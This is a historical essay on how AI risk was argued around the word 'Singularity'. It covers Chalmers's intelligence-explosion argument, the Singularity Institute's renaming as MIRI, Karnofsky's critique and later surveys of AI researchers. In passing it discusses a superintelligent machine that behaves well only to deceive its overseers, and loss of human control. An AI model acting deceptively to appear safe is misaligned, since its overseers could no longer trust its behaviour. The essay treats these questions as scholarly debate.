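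The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. It suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable, though the chairs gave hardly any of those reasons in the interim report. Even so, members favoured some work that the Singularity Institute would have welcomed. They agreed that more research would be valuable on how to understand and verify everything a complex system might do, and some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so that technical work could establish how likely each version was.

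The word affected how the chairs saw the debate. They described a range of popular opinion with Kurzweil's "technological singularity" at the utopian end and runaway robots from novels and films at the other. The institute's position, that an intelligence explosion could turn out well or badly depending on what people did beforehand, doesn't fit on that range. But a better name would probably not have changed the verdict, because the panel also doubted that a loss of control would happen when the chairs described it in plain words.

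In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides for a talk given about five years after the panel, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside the field and had struck the panel as alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". He said a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines were at last beginning to see and hear after more than fifty years of trying. He did not mention anyone finding better words for the danger.

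### Chalmers's argument

The most careful academic case for taking the idea seriously grew out of a Singularity Summit. David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, had thought about an intelligence explosion as a graduate student in the early 1990s, and first came across the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997. An invitation to speak at the 2009 Summit led him to write a long paper on the subject, which the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published in 2010. On the problem of giving machines good values, he referred readers to the institute's *Creating Friendly AI* for a much fuller treatment. In this case the movement did bring an established philosopher to AI risk, although he was already interested in it.

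Chalmers thought it a shame that academics had neglected the subject. Good had been an eminent scholar, but few people had appreciated his article, and most of the later discussion had taken place in internet forums, in popular books and at the institute's workshops. Chalmers suggested that the idea's "highly speculative flavor" had perhaps put academics off. He did not blame the word "singularity", which he kept for his title and used only to mean Good's intelligence explosion.

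He distinguished three levels. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as he or she is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. Unless something prevents it, people will build AI before long.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon afterwards, with the same proviso.
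3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon afterwards, again with the same proviso.
4. So, unless something prevents it, there will be AI++.

"Before long" here means within centuries, and "soon afterwards" means within decades. Chalmers chose these generous limits because he thought the hard part of AI was finding the right software, so hardware trends were a poor guide to dates. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. The proviso covers anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban.

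Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. One was that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, ought to manage it much faster. He measured intelligence purely by behaviour, so his argument did not depend on whether such a machine would be conscious, the question that had taken up so much of *IEEE Spectrum*'s issue.

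The second premise depends on whether people build the first AI by a method that is easy to improve. Chalmers pointed out that ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce cleverer babies. A perfect simulation of a brain would also be only as clever as the brain. Designers can improve a learning program's algorithm or train it for longer, however, and Chalmers expected people to reach AI by a method they could improve in this way, or to find one soon after.

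The third premise is Good's argument. It rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design one that is 10 percent more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows by a factor of 1.1ⁿ after n generations, which passes 100 at the 49th generation. But if the gain starts at 10 percent and halves with each generation, even an infinite number of generations leaves the machines only about 21 percent more intelligent than at the start.

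Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious threat to the argument, apart from a decision not to build the machines. He answered that small differences in ability seem to make large differences to what people design. His example was Alan Turing, who was not very different from an average person, yet whose work led to the computer. The example is suggestive at best, since Turing also had unusual training and very able colleagues, and a single case can't show that the pattern continues far above the human level.

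A critic may also reply that intelligence is not one thing, or that nobody can measure it in machines. Chalmers showed that the argument does not depend on a general notion of intelligence. It requires only an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, where a better programmer can write a program that is even better at programming. The explosion then spreads to any other ability that increases with the first. How many do so is an open question, though Chalmers thought scientific ability a more likely candidate than happiness.

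Chalmers concluded that the most likely obstacle to a singularity was motivation, because people, or the machines themselves, might choose not to build more intelligent machines, but he was not counting on this. When he discussed the idea with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent such AI, for fear that a foreign power would build it first.

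### The replies

The journal published 26 commentaries. In his 2012 response, Chalmers counted about fifteen that thought a singularity likely or at least discussed it sympathetically, three that were mildly sceptical and about seven that rejected it outright. These figures do not represent academic opinion in general, because the contributors were people willing to write about the subject, including Kurzweil. It is more telling that few of the sceptics addressed the argument. Chalmers was judging his own critics, but by his count four of the seven who rejected his conclusion never really said which premise they thought was false.

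Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, did engage with it, arguing that a series of ever smaller improvements approaches a limit and never gets past it. Chalmers replied that his definitions ruled this out because they required every generation to improve on the last by at least a fixed amount. This is logically correct, but it leaves open whether real machines could keep up such gains, which McDermott doubted. Chalmers agreed that this was the crucial issue and was disappointed that none of the 26 had concentrated on it.

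A teacher in one of his audiences had come closer, with a parody of Good's argument. The teacher imagined a superteacher, better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen, although the reasoning has the same form as Good's. Presumably teaching soon reaches the limits of the pupil's brain. Machines may not have that problem, but somebody has to show that they don't.

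Two of the best-known philosophers to reply had less to say about the premises. Dennett (2012), in *The mystery of David Chalmers*, treated Chalmers's paper as a cunning detective story. Chalmers thought Dennett had misread it as being about consciousness. Dennett's one concrete objection was that any measure of intelligence people devise will be centred on people. Chalmers answered that it would then at least measure something they care about. Prinz (2012) drew on the idea that superintelligent beings would run many simulated worlds. He argued that if a singularity is likely, it has probably happened already, and we are living in one of those simulations. Our creators would then probably shut us down before we could build anything that threatened them. Chalmers thought they might not be watching, just as scientists leave simulations running overnight.

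Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute and Nick Bostrom, who both took AI risk seriously, made the criticism that most clearly changed Chalmers's argument. They replied to his argument from evolution that intelligence might be so hard to evolve that it appears on hardly any planets. Anyone who wonders about this must live on one of those planets, so the evolution of intelligence here is poor evidence that it is easy to produce. Chalmers found the objection strong enough to demote the argument from evolution to a supporting role.

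Some critics thought there were better things to worry about. McDermott named environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war, and Dennett named society's dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that even a 1 percent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it, which would leave thousands free to think about the internet and millions about the environment.

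### Belief as faith

Eden, Moor and colleagues tried to bring the whole debate into one academic book, *Singularity Hypotheses* (2013, copyright 2012). Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012) wrote a chapter for the Singularity Institute. To narrow the dispute, they did not assume that intelligent machines would be conscious or would work like ordinary computers, so the standard philosophical objections on those points did not affect their argument.

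Many of the chapters come with short replies. An online table of contents, *The Singularity Hypothesis*, has a part headed "Skepticism", which contains a reprint of the AAAI panel's report and two chapters that treat belief in the Singularity as a kind of faith. Diane Proudfoot compared the hope of living on as software with the doctrine of resurrection, and suggested that both help people cope with the fear of death. Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello found neither a proof nor adequate evidence that machine intelligence would explode, and concluded that believers were "fideists", people who believe on faith alone.

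Bringsjord and his co-authors required too much certainty. They argued, among other things, that nobody can be certain human-level AI is possible, but Chalmers had never claimed to be certain. He thought it only somewhat more likely than not within the century. Most forecasts about technology or politics would also count as faith by this standard. In his reply to the chapter, Vinge similarly argued that people who plan for an uncertain future have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each.

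By then the comparison with religion was common. Horvitz himself said in a newspaper interview in the summer of 2009 that technologists were offering almost religious visions that had something in common with the Rapture. The panel's interim report contains no such remark. Scholars of religion developed the comparison further. Robert Geraci found that popular authors on robotics and AI nearly all reject the God of Judaism and Christianity, but write about the future in terms that come from those religions. The theologian Ronald Cole-Turner (2012) compared Kurzweil with Hal Lindsey, a bestselling American writer on the end of the world.

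This is a fair description of some believers. Kurzweil promised the end of death and the remaking of the body, and he gave a date for both. He was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, so he needs medical progress to keep him alive until then. Someone with so much to gain has a strong motive to find the evidence convincing. The comparison with religion also applies to the pessimists. The end of the world is a religious theme too, and a small group that believes it alone has seen the danger, and that its work may save everyone, looks a good deal like a sect.

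None of this shows that the danger is unreal. Nuclear war would also be a sort of judgement day, and nuclear missiles are real. The motives of believers matter when their word is the only evidence. Anyone who accepts 2045 because Kurzweil seems sure of it should believe it less after learning how much he wants it to be true. But an argument with stated premises doesn't depend on anybody's word, and a critic has to say which premise is false. Even in the two chapters on faith, Proudfoot noted that her explanation did not falsify the Singularity hypothesis, and Bringsjord and his co-authors said explicitly that they were not arguing that the Singularity would never come.

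A comparison with religion can be a real objection if it identifies a flaw in the reasoning. The philosopher John Danaher later made such a comparison in *Why AI doomsayers are like sceptical theists and why it matters*. Sceptical theists hold that suffering that looks pointless is no evidence against God, because God may have reasons beyond human understanding. Danaher saw similar reasoning in Bostrom's case for AI risk. If a superintelligent machine might behave well only to deceive people, its good behaviour is no evidence that it is safe. A claim that no observation could count against is a problem whatever the motives of the person making it.

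Horgan had made a cruder version of the charge when he called the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy, and in their later exchange he asked Yudkowsky why that was wrong. Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was trying to predict facts about the world "by psychoanalyzing people". He argued that some people would be escapists whether or not an intelligence explosion was possible, so finding them among the believers was not strong evidence either way. The relevant question, in his view, was whether the chain reaction of improvements described in his 2007 essay would continue or fizzle out.

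Yudkowsky thought the available evidence favoured an intelligence explosion. Chess programs had not run into diminishing returns once they passed the best human players, and humans had become far more capable than chimpanzees without vastly larger brains. Both facts suggest that the human level is not a natural limit. They are weaker evidence for the chain reaction, because human programmers improved the chess programs and natural selection improved the brains, so neither was redesigning itself.

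## Why the Singularity Institute changed its name, 2012–2013

In June 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's executive director since the previous November, asked supporters on LessWrong whether the institute should change its name, in *Suggest alternate names for the “Singularity Institute”* (2012). He wrote that a clever potential supporter had come across the institute's website and sent its summary of its case to an AI researcher, asking whether these people were serious. The researcher replied with a critique of Kurzweil's curves. According to Muehlhauser, the summary did not mention accelerating change, and most of the institute's researchers had no firm view on Moore's law. He concluded that the researcher had stopped reading at the word "Singularity".

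Muehlhauser also had a friend in Britain who never used the word when talking about AI risk, because people he knew thought Kurzweil's Singularity was "a bit mental". One reader objected that the researcher in the first story might have read the summary, or at least skimmed it. Its opening paragraph described AI going through a cascade of self-improvements once it passed a certain level, and anyone already thinking of Kurzweil could mistake that for accelerating change. In that case, the institute needed a better first paragraph whether or not it changed its name.

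Muehlhauser offered four alternatives that he had not spent long on: A.I. Impacts Research, Beneficial Architectures Research, the Center for AI Safety and the I.J. Good Institute. Other organisations later took the names Center for AI Safety and AI Impacts. He added that changing the name had not originally been his idea, and that the institute would almost certainly keep its name for at least another year. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* shows that the institute even moved its website to singularity.org in the second half of that month.

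### The argument among supporters

Readers had already helped name the institute's rationality-training offshoot, the Center for Applied Rationality, in response to *Help! Name suggestions needed for Rationality-Inst!* They were enthusiastic about suggesting names for the institute itself. Their ideas included LessDoomed, Cyberdyne Systems (the company behind the killer machines in the *Terminator* films) and selling the naming rights to IBM.

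Several readers had stories like Muehlhauser's. One knew a prestigious academic who had dismissed the institute out of hand because of its name. Another thought that a famous researcher or donor might approve of the work but not want to be associated with the word, and suggested choosing a name that such people would enjoy mentioning to their families at dinner. A third thought that keeping the name and explaining it better would backfire, because someone who associates the Singularity with Kurzweil's curves would hear a lecture on the word's different senses as "internal doctrinal squabbling" among people he had already decided to ignore.

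The name also had defenders. It stood out among the many institutes with "artificial intelligence" in their titles, and it had years of publicity behind it. One reader argued that people who liked Kurzweil's kind of Singularity would naturally come across the institute, and that some of them were clever and comfortable with strange ideas. This reader believed that Louie Helm, the institute's director of development, had found it that way. Someone replying to *The Singularity Wars* the following year gave a slightly different account, counting Helm among those who came through the institute's writings on AI. The confusion with Kurzweil could even help the institute. One hostile reader admitted to having once mixed him up with Yudkowsky, and to having thought better of the institute in the belief that Yudkowsky had invented character-recognition software.

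The same defender of the name proposed that the Singularity Institute keep running the Summit while the people who worked on AI risk moved to a new organization. Another reader liked the idea but pointed out that the Summit brought in a lot of the institute's money. Within six months the institute had arranged a similar split and found a buyer to pay for it.

The proposed replacements also had problems. "Friendly" was a technical term at the institute, but outsiders might think a Center for Friendly AI made companion androids. "Safety", which seemed to be the favourite, reminded one reader of parents telling children to wear seatbelts. Another asked who would want to join people worrying about the safety of something that did not exist yet. I. J. Good's name was also proposed, but hardly anyone outside LessWrong had heard of him. Beneficial Architectures Research sounded like an organisation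 concerned with buildings.

One reader doubted that the academic who dismissed the institute for its name would have accepted its claims under any other, since many of its premises seemed more far-fetched than a singularity. The AI researchers on the Asilomar panel had been sceptical of a loss of control even when it was described in plain words. If most of the people repelled by the name would have left after the first page anyway, a new name would help the institute very little. It would still help somewhat, because a person who reads a page can say which claim put him off, and the institute can then try to answer.

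The hostile reader objected on principle, arguing that outsiders can learn something about researchers from the name they choose, and that "Singularity Institute" let people easily spot a crank organisation. The reader said that changing the name to attract donations would remove this warning without changing anything else, and that "Center for AI Safety" would also mislead because it suggested work on things like self-driving cars, which the institute did not do. Others called this reader a troll, but one conceded that the comments made sense "despite the source and tone", and that a move to a more euphemistic name looked suspicious.

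The objection is fair to some of the proposals, but it is less convincing as a defence of the old name, which also misled people. Someone who rejected the institute because he disbelieved Kurzweil's curves was rejecting it for a claim it did not make.

Another reader asked whether anybody had rigorous evidence that the institute needed a new name, since it was considering an expensive and risky step "on the basis of mere anecdote", but nobody produced any. The problem could easily have been larger than the anecdotes suggested, because the institute heard about a lost supporter only if somebody told it, as Muehlhauser's potential supporter had. It could also have been smaller, since people remember a story about a misunderstanding and forget the many conversations in which the word caused no trouble.

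The institute could have settled this by sending the same summary to AI researchers, half of them under the old name and half under a new one, and comparing the replies. But this would not have been easy for a small charity. If one researcher in five dismissed the summary under the old name and one in ten under the new, the institute would have needed about 200 replies for each name to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

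### The sale

Singularity University had approached the institute about buying the Summit in late 2011, more than six months before Muehlhauser's post. He disclosed this in MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), in a tribute to Michael Vassar, the former president who had built up the conference. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the institute decided in mid-2012 to enter negotiations and, provisionally, to do less public outreach if the deal went through. The June post does not mention any of this. The offer may have prompted the question about the name, or doubts about the name may have made the institute more willing to sell.

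Singularity University (2012) announced on 6 December that it was buying the Summit, the Singularity Institute brand and the singularity.org address, and that the institute would carry on "under a new brand to be determined". The announcement did not give the price, but Muehlhauser later called it a sizable chunk of funding and compared the sale to a start-up founder's successful exit. Most of the money went into a fund for a future team of Friendly AI researchers. The university planned to expand the Summit to cover the subjects of its own courses, including energy, medicine and design.

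In the press release, Muehlhauser said that the meaning of "Singularity" had "broadened" since 2000, and that the institute would change its name to prevent future confusion between the two organisations. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) gave the same reason, "to reduce brand confusion". The press release itself shows this confusion. Its first paragraph names the Singularity Institute as the founder of the Summit, but a later passage names Kurzweil and Thiel.

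Supporters disagreed about how often people mixed up the institute and the university. One had heard the mistake from almost everyone who didn't know both organizations well, including nearly every journalist. Another had seen it online only once, in a British newspaper. Explaining the difference didn't always help. One person heard that the university had bought the Summit from the institute, then wrote to the institute to offer his product now that it had acquired the Summit.

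Two reasons for the change are on record. Muehlhauser worried in June that people mistook the institute's claims for Kurzweil's, and in December that they mistook the institute for the university. The second reason is better documented, and it explains why the change was unavoidable, since the institute had sold its brand. The June post helps to explain why it was willing to sell. Muehlhauser unsurprisingly did not repeat his June complaint that people found the word a bit crazy, because the December announcement was a joint press release with the organisation that had just bought the name.

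### A deliberately dull name

On 30 January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the announcement, MIRI conceded that the new name did not express what it did in any detail, and called this "a feature, not a bug". In its market research, researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They also warned that an organisation's work changes over time, so its name should be very general. MIRI's examples of general names included the Stanford AI Laboratory and the Institute for Advanced Study.

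This is the closest thing to systematic evidence in the episode, but it is thin. In its announcement, the institute did not state how many people it asked, how it found them or which names it showed them. The finding also concerns narrow names generally, and especially their effect on possible employees. "Singularity Institute" presumably did badly with them, but "Center for AI Safety" would have had the same fault. Instead of the favourite from the June discussion, the institute chose a name closer to what few people there had suggested, one that left out safety and friendliness and sounded like a respectable place for technical research.

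In *The Singularity Wars*, Joshua Fox was pleased that the institute had dropped two embarrassing terms at once, "Singularity" and "artificial intelligence". The latter had been taboo in the software industry since enthusiasm for it collapsed in the early 1990s. Fox had worked for a start-up that avoided the phrase even inside the office, though one of its founders had a master's degree in it. The old name also had practical faults. For months Fox kept mistakenly going to siai.org, which belonged to the Self Insurance Association of Illinois.

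He wondered whether the new name was too broad, since any AI laboratory could have used it. Someone who heard the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute would not think of Kurzweil, but might well assume that the institute was trying to build intelligent machines as fast as possible. The founders had originally aimed to do that, but MIRI now existed largely to warn people against it.

Muehlhauser also retitled one of his own books at about the same time. *Facing the Singularity*, a popular introduction to the institute's case, still had that title in MIRI's January newsletter. On 1 February, two days after announcing its new name, MIRI published the book as *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser, 2013). Singularity University had bought a brand and a conference, and its announcement does not mention book titles, so the sale probably did not require the change. The retitling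 suggests that Muehlhauser still wanted to keep his argument apart from Kurzweil's, although he may just have wanted the book to match the institute's new name.

The new title should have been more precise, because "intelligence explosion" has only one of the three meanings of "Singularity". But Muehlhauser still conflated separate claims when he introduced the book. He said that machines would surpass human levels of intelligence and ability some time this century, and called this event the "intelligence explosion", although machines could surpass people without Good's runaway process.

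### A critic whom the name did not deter

On 11 May 2012, five weeks before Muehlhauser asked about the name, Holden Karnofsky posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong. Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities to donors, and he explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. His post was the most thorough outside criticism the institute had yet received. If the name was the main thing putting careful outsiders off, it should be among his reasons.

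Karnofsky's first objection was that the institute's own plan was too dangerous. He put the probability of disaster at more than 90 percent if the institute switched on an AI far more intelligent than people, even if the institute believed the goals it had written for the AI were safe and a hundred of the world's most able and best-qualified people had checked the proof. He argued that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way, and that by the institute's own account even a small error here would probably be fatal.

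He also accused the institute of ignoring a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, displays the best route and lets the driver decide whether to follow it. An agent could do the same calculation but would then drive the route itself. Karnofsky expected that people could build even a very general AI as a tool and then use it to help make agents safe. He thought the institute's focus on agents was steering people towards the more dangerous design.

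Yudkowsky replied that calling a machine a tool makes it sound safer but does not make the mathematics of a safe design much easier, though he did not completely deny a difference in safety. A systems administrator gave a more practical answer. When he writes a program that answers some question reliably, he soon gives it the power to act on the answer, because he does not want to keep being interrupted. So even if tools are safer, their owners have a reason to turn them into agents.

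Karnofsky's third objection was that the institute's picture of the future was too specific. He argued that specialised AI might change the world so much before general AI arrived that existing theories of Friendliness would be useless. Some of the institute's work struck him as "a bit like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". He thought it more than 90 percent likely that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

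His criticism of the organisation was harsher. A reader reposted it separately for discussion as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*. Karnofsky thought the institute had argued its case poorly, had few impressive endorsements and avoided tests of its own ability. He thought its staff seemed to believe without good evidence that they were unusually rational, and spent most of their time on things other than AI or the theory of making it safe. The institute had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080.

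None of these objections is about the name, and Karnofsky did not confuse Kurzweil's views with the institute's. Supporters had cited Kurzweil and Thiel as impressive backers. After watching both men speak at Singularity Summits, Karnofsky thought that they disagreed with the institute about safety, and that he agreed with them. He suspected that they supported it for the sake of the Summit, or to encourage interest in ambitious technology. The institute's place in the Singularity movement therefore counted against it a little, because its most famous backers did not seem to share its main concern, and a different name would not have changed their views.

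The word "Singularity" had not kept Karnofsky away either. In a blog post for GiveWell (2010), he concluded that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors, but he planned to attend that year's Singularity Summit and encouraged others to consider going. He also thought that reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising cause for philanthropy. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined Karnofsky's first conversation with Jaan Tallinn about the institute in 2011 and commented on a draft of Karnofsky's 2012 critique. Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had for some time seen his main disagreement with most of MIRI's supporters as one about whether a tiny chance of an enormous benefit is a good enough reason to donate.

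Karnofsky listed things that might change his mind, such as clear published answers to his objections, impressive achievements and better endorsements. A new name would not have provided any of these. But he was not typical of people who give an unfamiliar charity thirty seconds. GiveWell's followers kept asking him to evaluate the institute, so he had a reason to keep reading that the AI researcher in Muehlhauser's story did not. His critique shows that the institute had serious problems apart from its name, but not how many people stopped reading before they noticed those problems.

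### Everything changed at once

Muehlhauser saw a draft of the critique before Karnofsky published it. He replied that the complaints were generally either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, or wrong but not yet clearly answered in writing. He was already working on the problems he conceded. When he became executive director and phoned the institute's advisers, most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked them for advice. He read what experts recommended, asked people who had solved the same problems, and did what they said. He admitted that much of this advice was in a *For Dummies* book about running a non-profit. By the end of 2012 the institute had its first comprehensive database of donors, better accounting and a monthly newsletter.

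Its activities and staff changed as well. In December 2012, Muehlhauser announced that after twelve years of building a movement it was time to say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". The institute had sold the Summit to Singularity University and handed its rationality training to the Center for Applied Rationality. In April, after consulting more than twenty outside advisers, MIRI (2013) set out a strategy of less public outreach and more mathematics. Amy Willey, who had organised the last three Summits, moved away at the end of 2012, and Michael Anissimov, who had spent years explaining the Singularity to the public, left in January. MIRI's *March Newsletter* attributed his departure to the sale of the Summit and major changes in communications strategy.

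The reasons people gave for the turn to research had little to do with the name. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a MIRI participant said that somebody had to start making technical progress because nobody else would, and that some insights into strategy would only come from doing the research.

So much changed at the institute in about eighteen months that a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of the new name. The old website at singularity.org had averaged 14,843 visitors a month, and the new one at intelligence.org averaged 28,613. But the site also had a new design and new material, and Yudkowsky was still publishing chapters of his Harry Potter story, which by then was the most common way MIRI's donors and researchers had first encountered its circle. Newsletter subscriptions rose by only about 10 percent in the same year. Neither figure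 shows whether the visitors were the sceptical researchers Muehlhauser had hoped to reach.

The institute's academic standing improved in 2013, and Muehlhauser had an explanation besides the new name. In *Greetings from The Executive Director*, a newsletter from that spring, he remarked that mathematics had attracted academic attention much faster than philosophy or technological forecasting. The institute's first mathematical result was a way for a formal system to assign probabilities to statements about its own truth, which avoids some classic paradoxes of self-reference. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, commented on the draft within hours. A mathematician would probably rather open a paper from a Machine Intelligence Research Institute than one from a Singularity Institute, but would also much rather open a paper with a theorem in it than an essay about the future. Both changes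 came in 2013, so their effects are hard to separate.

Some of the improvement came before the new name, though the old name may have made it harder. By Muehlhauser's count, which included several papers that publishers had delayed until 2013, the Singularity Institute produced more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all its earlier years combined. It was also the institute's best year for fundraising. The November workshop that led to the mathematical result took place under the old name. In December the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA invited its staff to a talk by visitors from the Singularity Institute, and the invitation advertised the Summit. The new edition of the field's standard textbook had already mentioned Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky in 2009.

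The new name did not make strangers receptive either. In his review of 2013, Muehlhauser judged that talking to people about superintelligence at networking events had produced "negligible value", however he presented it, unless they already knew about related ideas such as effective altruism or global catastrophic risks. MIRI invited several major journalists to each of two events that year, but no major press stories followed. These are one man's impressions less than a year after the change, but they support the reader who had doubted that a better name would win over people who found the claims themselves too strange.

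The name change also did not end the institute's association with the Singularity. In July 2014, eighteen months after the change, Phylobotanist followed a link to MIRI's website and, in *Singularitarians are really really really strange* (2014), described MIRI as "a kind of Singularitarian think tank". Phylobotanist explained that Singularitarians are convinced that progress is accelerating and will transform everything within a few decades. The same mistake had started the discussion in 2012, but Phylobotanist made it without seeing the word "Singularity" in the institute's name.

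## How AI risk was argued without the word, from 2014

Eighteen months after the Singularity Institute became MIRI, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought AI risk to the bestseller lists. Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, had spoken at the first Singularity Summit, but in the book he proposed "dispensing with" the word "singularity" for clarity. Bostrom (2014) wrote that people had used it "confusedly in many disparate senses", that it had acquired "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations", and that most of its meanings had nothing to do with his argument.

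Muehlhauser had made much the same two complaints in 2012. Bostrom kept only one of the ideas "Singularity" had covered, the intelligence explosion, and focused on the prospect that it would lead to superintelligence. He quoted Good's passage about the last invention and, unlike many people who quote it, included its final condition, about control.

Bostrom also distanced himself from Kurzweil's kind of evidence, extrapolation from past trends, although his first chapter opens with a very similar example. The economist Robin Hanson had estimated how long the world economy took to double in size: 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, 909 years in farming societies and 6.3 years in industrial ones. Another jump of similar size in the growth rate would mean a doubling about every two weeks. Bostrom found this suggestive but put little weight on it, and wrote that there were stronger reasons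 than such extrapolation to take machine intelligence seriously.

### Readers put the word back

Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, still read *Superintelligence* as a book about the singularity, which he regarded as a new religion for people without one. His main objection was an analogy with nineteenth-century engineering, in which better machine tools made more precise parts, which went into better machine tools. This cycle did not run away to perfect precision, as someone watching might have predicted, because each gain was harder than the last and no mechanical tool can shave off a single atom. Lawrence expected intelligence to have limits of some kind too, and complained that Bostrom had never properly defined it.

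The comparison shows how the feedback loop might fail, but not where the limit is. Precision improved enormously before atoms limited it, and a limit on intelligence far above the human level would not be very reassuring.

A long *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), also linked his book to the older movement. It correctly identified the intelligence explosion as the book's central concern, but traced Bostrom's interest to the 1990s, when he joined the transhumanists. The profile describes them as expecting advances in technology to converge in a transformation "known as the Singularity". This is the accelerating change sense of the word, which Bostrom had said his book was not about. In Khatchadourian's account, Bostrom had brought order to ideas that might otherwise not have survived outside a "half-crazy Internet ecosystem".

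Several of the people Khatchadourian quoted were as hostile as the critics of 2008 had been. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". Jaron Lanier of Microsoft said the debate was really about religion. Another leading researcher did not worry about AI "for the same reason I don't worry about overpopulation on Mars". None of these objections depends on the word "singularity".

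### "Robust and beneficial", then "transformative"

A more successful change of language came in January 2015 in an open letter on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI. The Future of Life Institute, a new organisation whose founders included Jaan Tallinn, published it after a conference in Puerto Rico. The letter, only a few paragraphs long, describes recent progress in tasks such as speech recognition and translation, says that the potential benefits are huge, and calls for research to make sure that AI systems "do what we want them to do". It does not mention a singularity, superintelligence or human extinction.

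Thousands of people signed, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, but the AI researchers' signatures mattered more. These researchers included Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the sceptical Asilomar panel; Thomas Dietterich, then president of the AAAI; and the machine-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Musk then gave the institute $10 million, and that summer it announced grants to 37 research teams.

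The wording may not be the only reason for this success, because signing the letter also meant agreeing to much less. A researcher who thought an intelligence explosion absurd could sign in good conscience, since even that researcher would want AI to do what people want. The more speculative material was in an attached research agenda, which used the term "intelligence explosion" but also discussed self-driving cars, jobs and software verification. The letter therefore shows that many AI researchers would support work on safety, but it is weak evidence of how many expected a catastrophe.

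Holden Karnofsky, who had thoroughly criticised the Singularity Institute in 2012, introduced the next substitute term. By May 2016 he was making AI risk a priority for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and needed a name for the kind of AI that mattered. He defined "transformative AI", roughly, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. One of his more specific tests was whether AI could do, at a similar cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016.

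Karnofsky said he used the term "transformative AI" because existing terms, such as "human-level AI", compared machines with people. He wanted to include systems that changed the world while lacking many human abilities, such as an AI that could do the work of scientists but had no social skills. His stated reason had little to do with reputation. He thought there was at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within twenty years.

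Because the definition refers to consequences, people may not be able to tell whether a system qualifies until the transition is well under way. It also relies on the same economic history that Bostrom had declined to use. But people can accept it without assuming that progress follows smooth curves or that there will be an intelligence explosion, and they can use it to discuss dangers without first settling how quickly machines will improve themselves.

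### Asking researchers about the argument itself

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace and long based at MIRI, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. The paper on the first survey was the 16th "most discussed" in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. One of the survey's questions describes the intelligence explosion without naming it, which is close to the experiment that the Singularity Institute never ran.

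AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked respondents how likely they thought an argument was to be "broadly correct". The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and in less than five years this loop could make progress more than ten times faster. Of the 299 people who answered, 29 percent thought the argument was likely or quite likely to be correct, 24 percent gave it about an even chance, and 47 percent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

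Two related questions asked respondents to assume that machines can already do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 20 percent chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster within two years of that point, and an 80 percent chance within thirty. The median chances that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions were 10 percent within two years and 60 percent within thirty. Both two-year medians were the same in 2016 and 2022. From 2016 to 2023, AI researchers typically saw a sudden explosion as a real but small possibility, and their median two-year answers did not change after ChatGPT was released.

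Their views on other questions did change. The table combines figures from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), who analysed the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the newest survey. AI Impacts ran that survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026.

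| Survey | Respondents | Want more priority for AI safety research | Even chance of machines beating people at every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 49% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 68% | 2059 |
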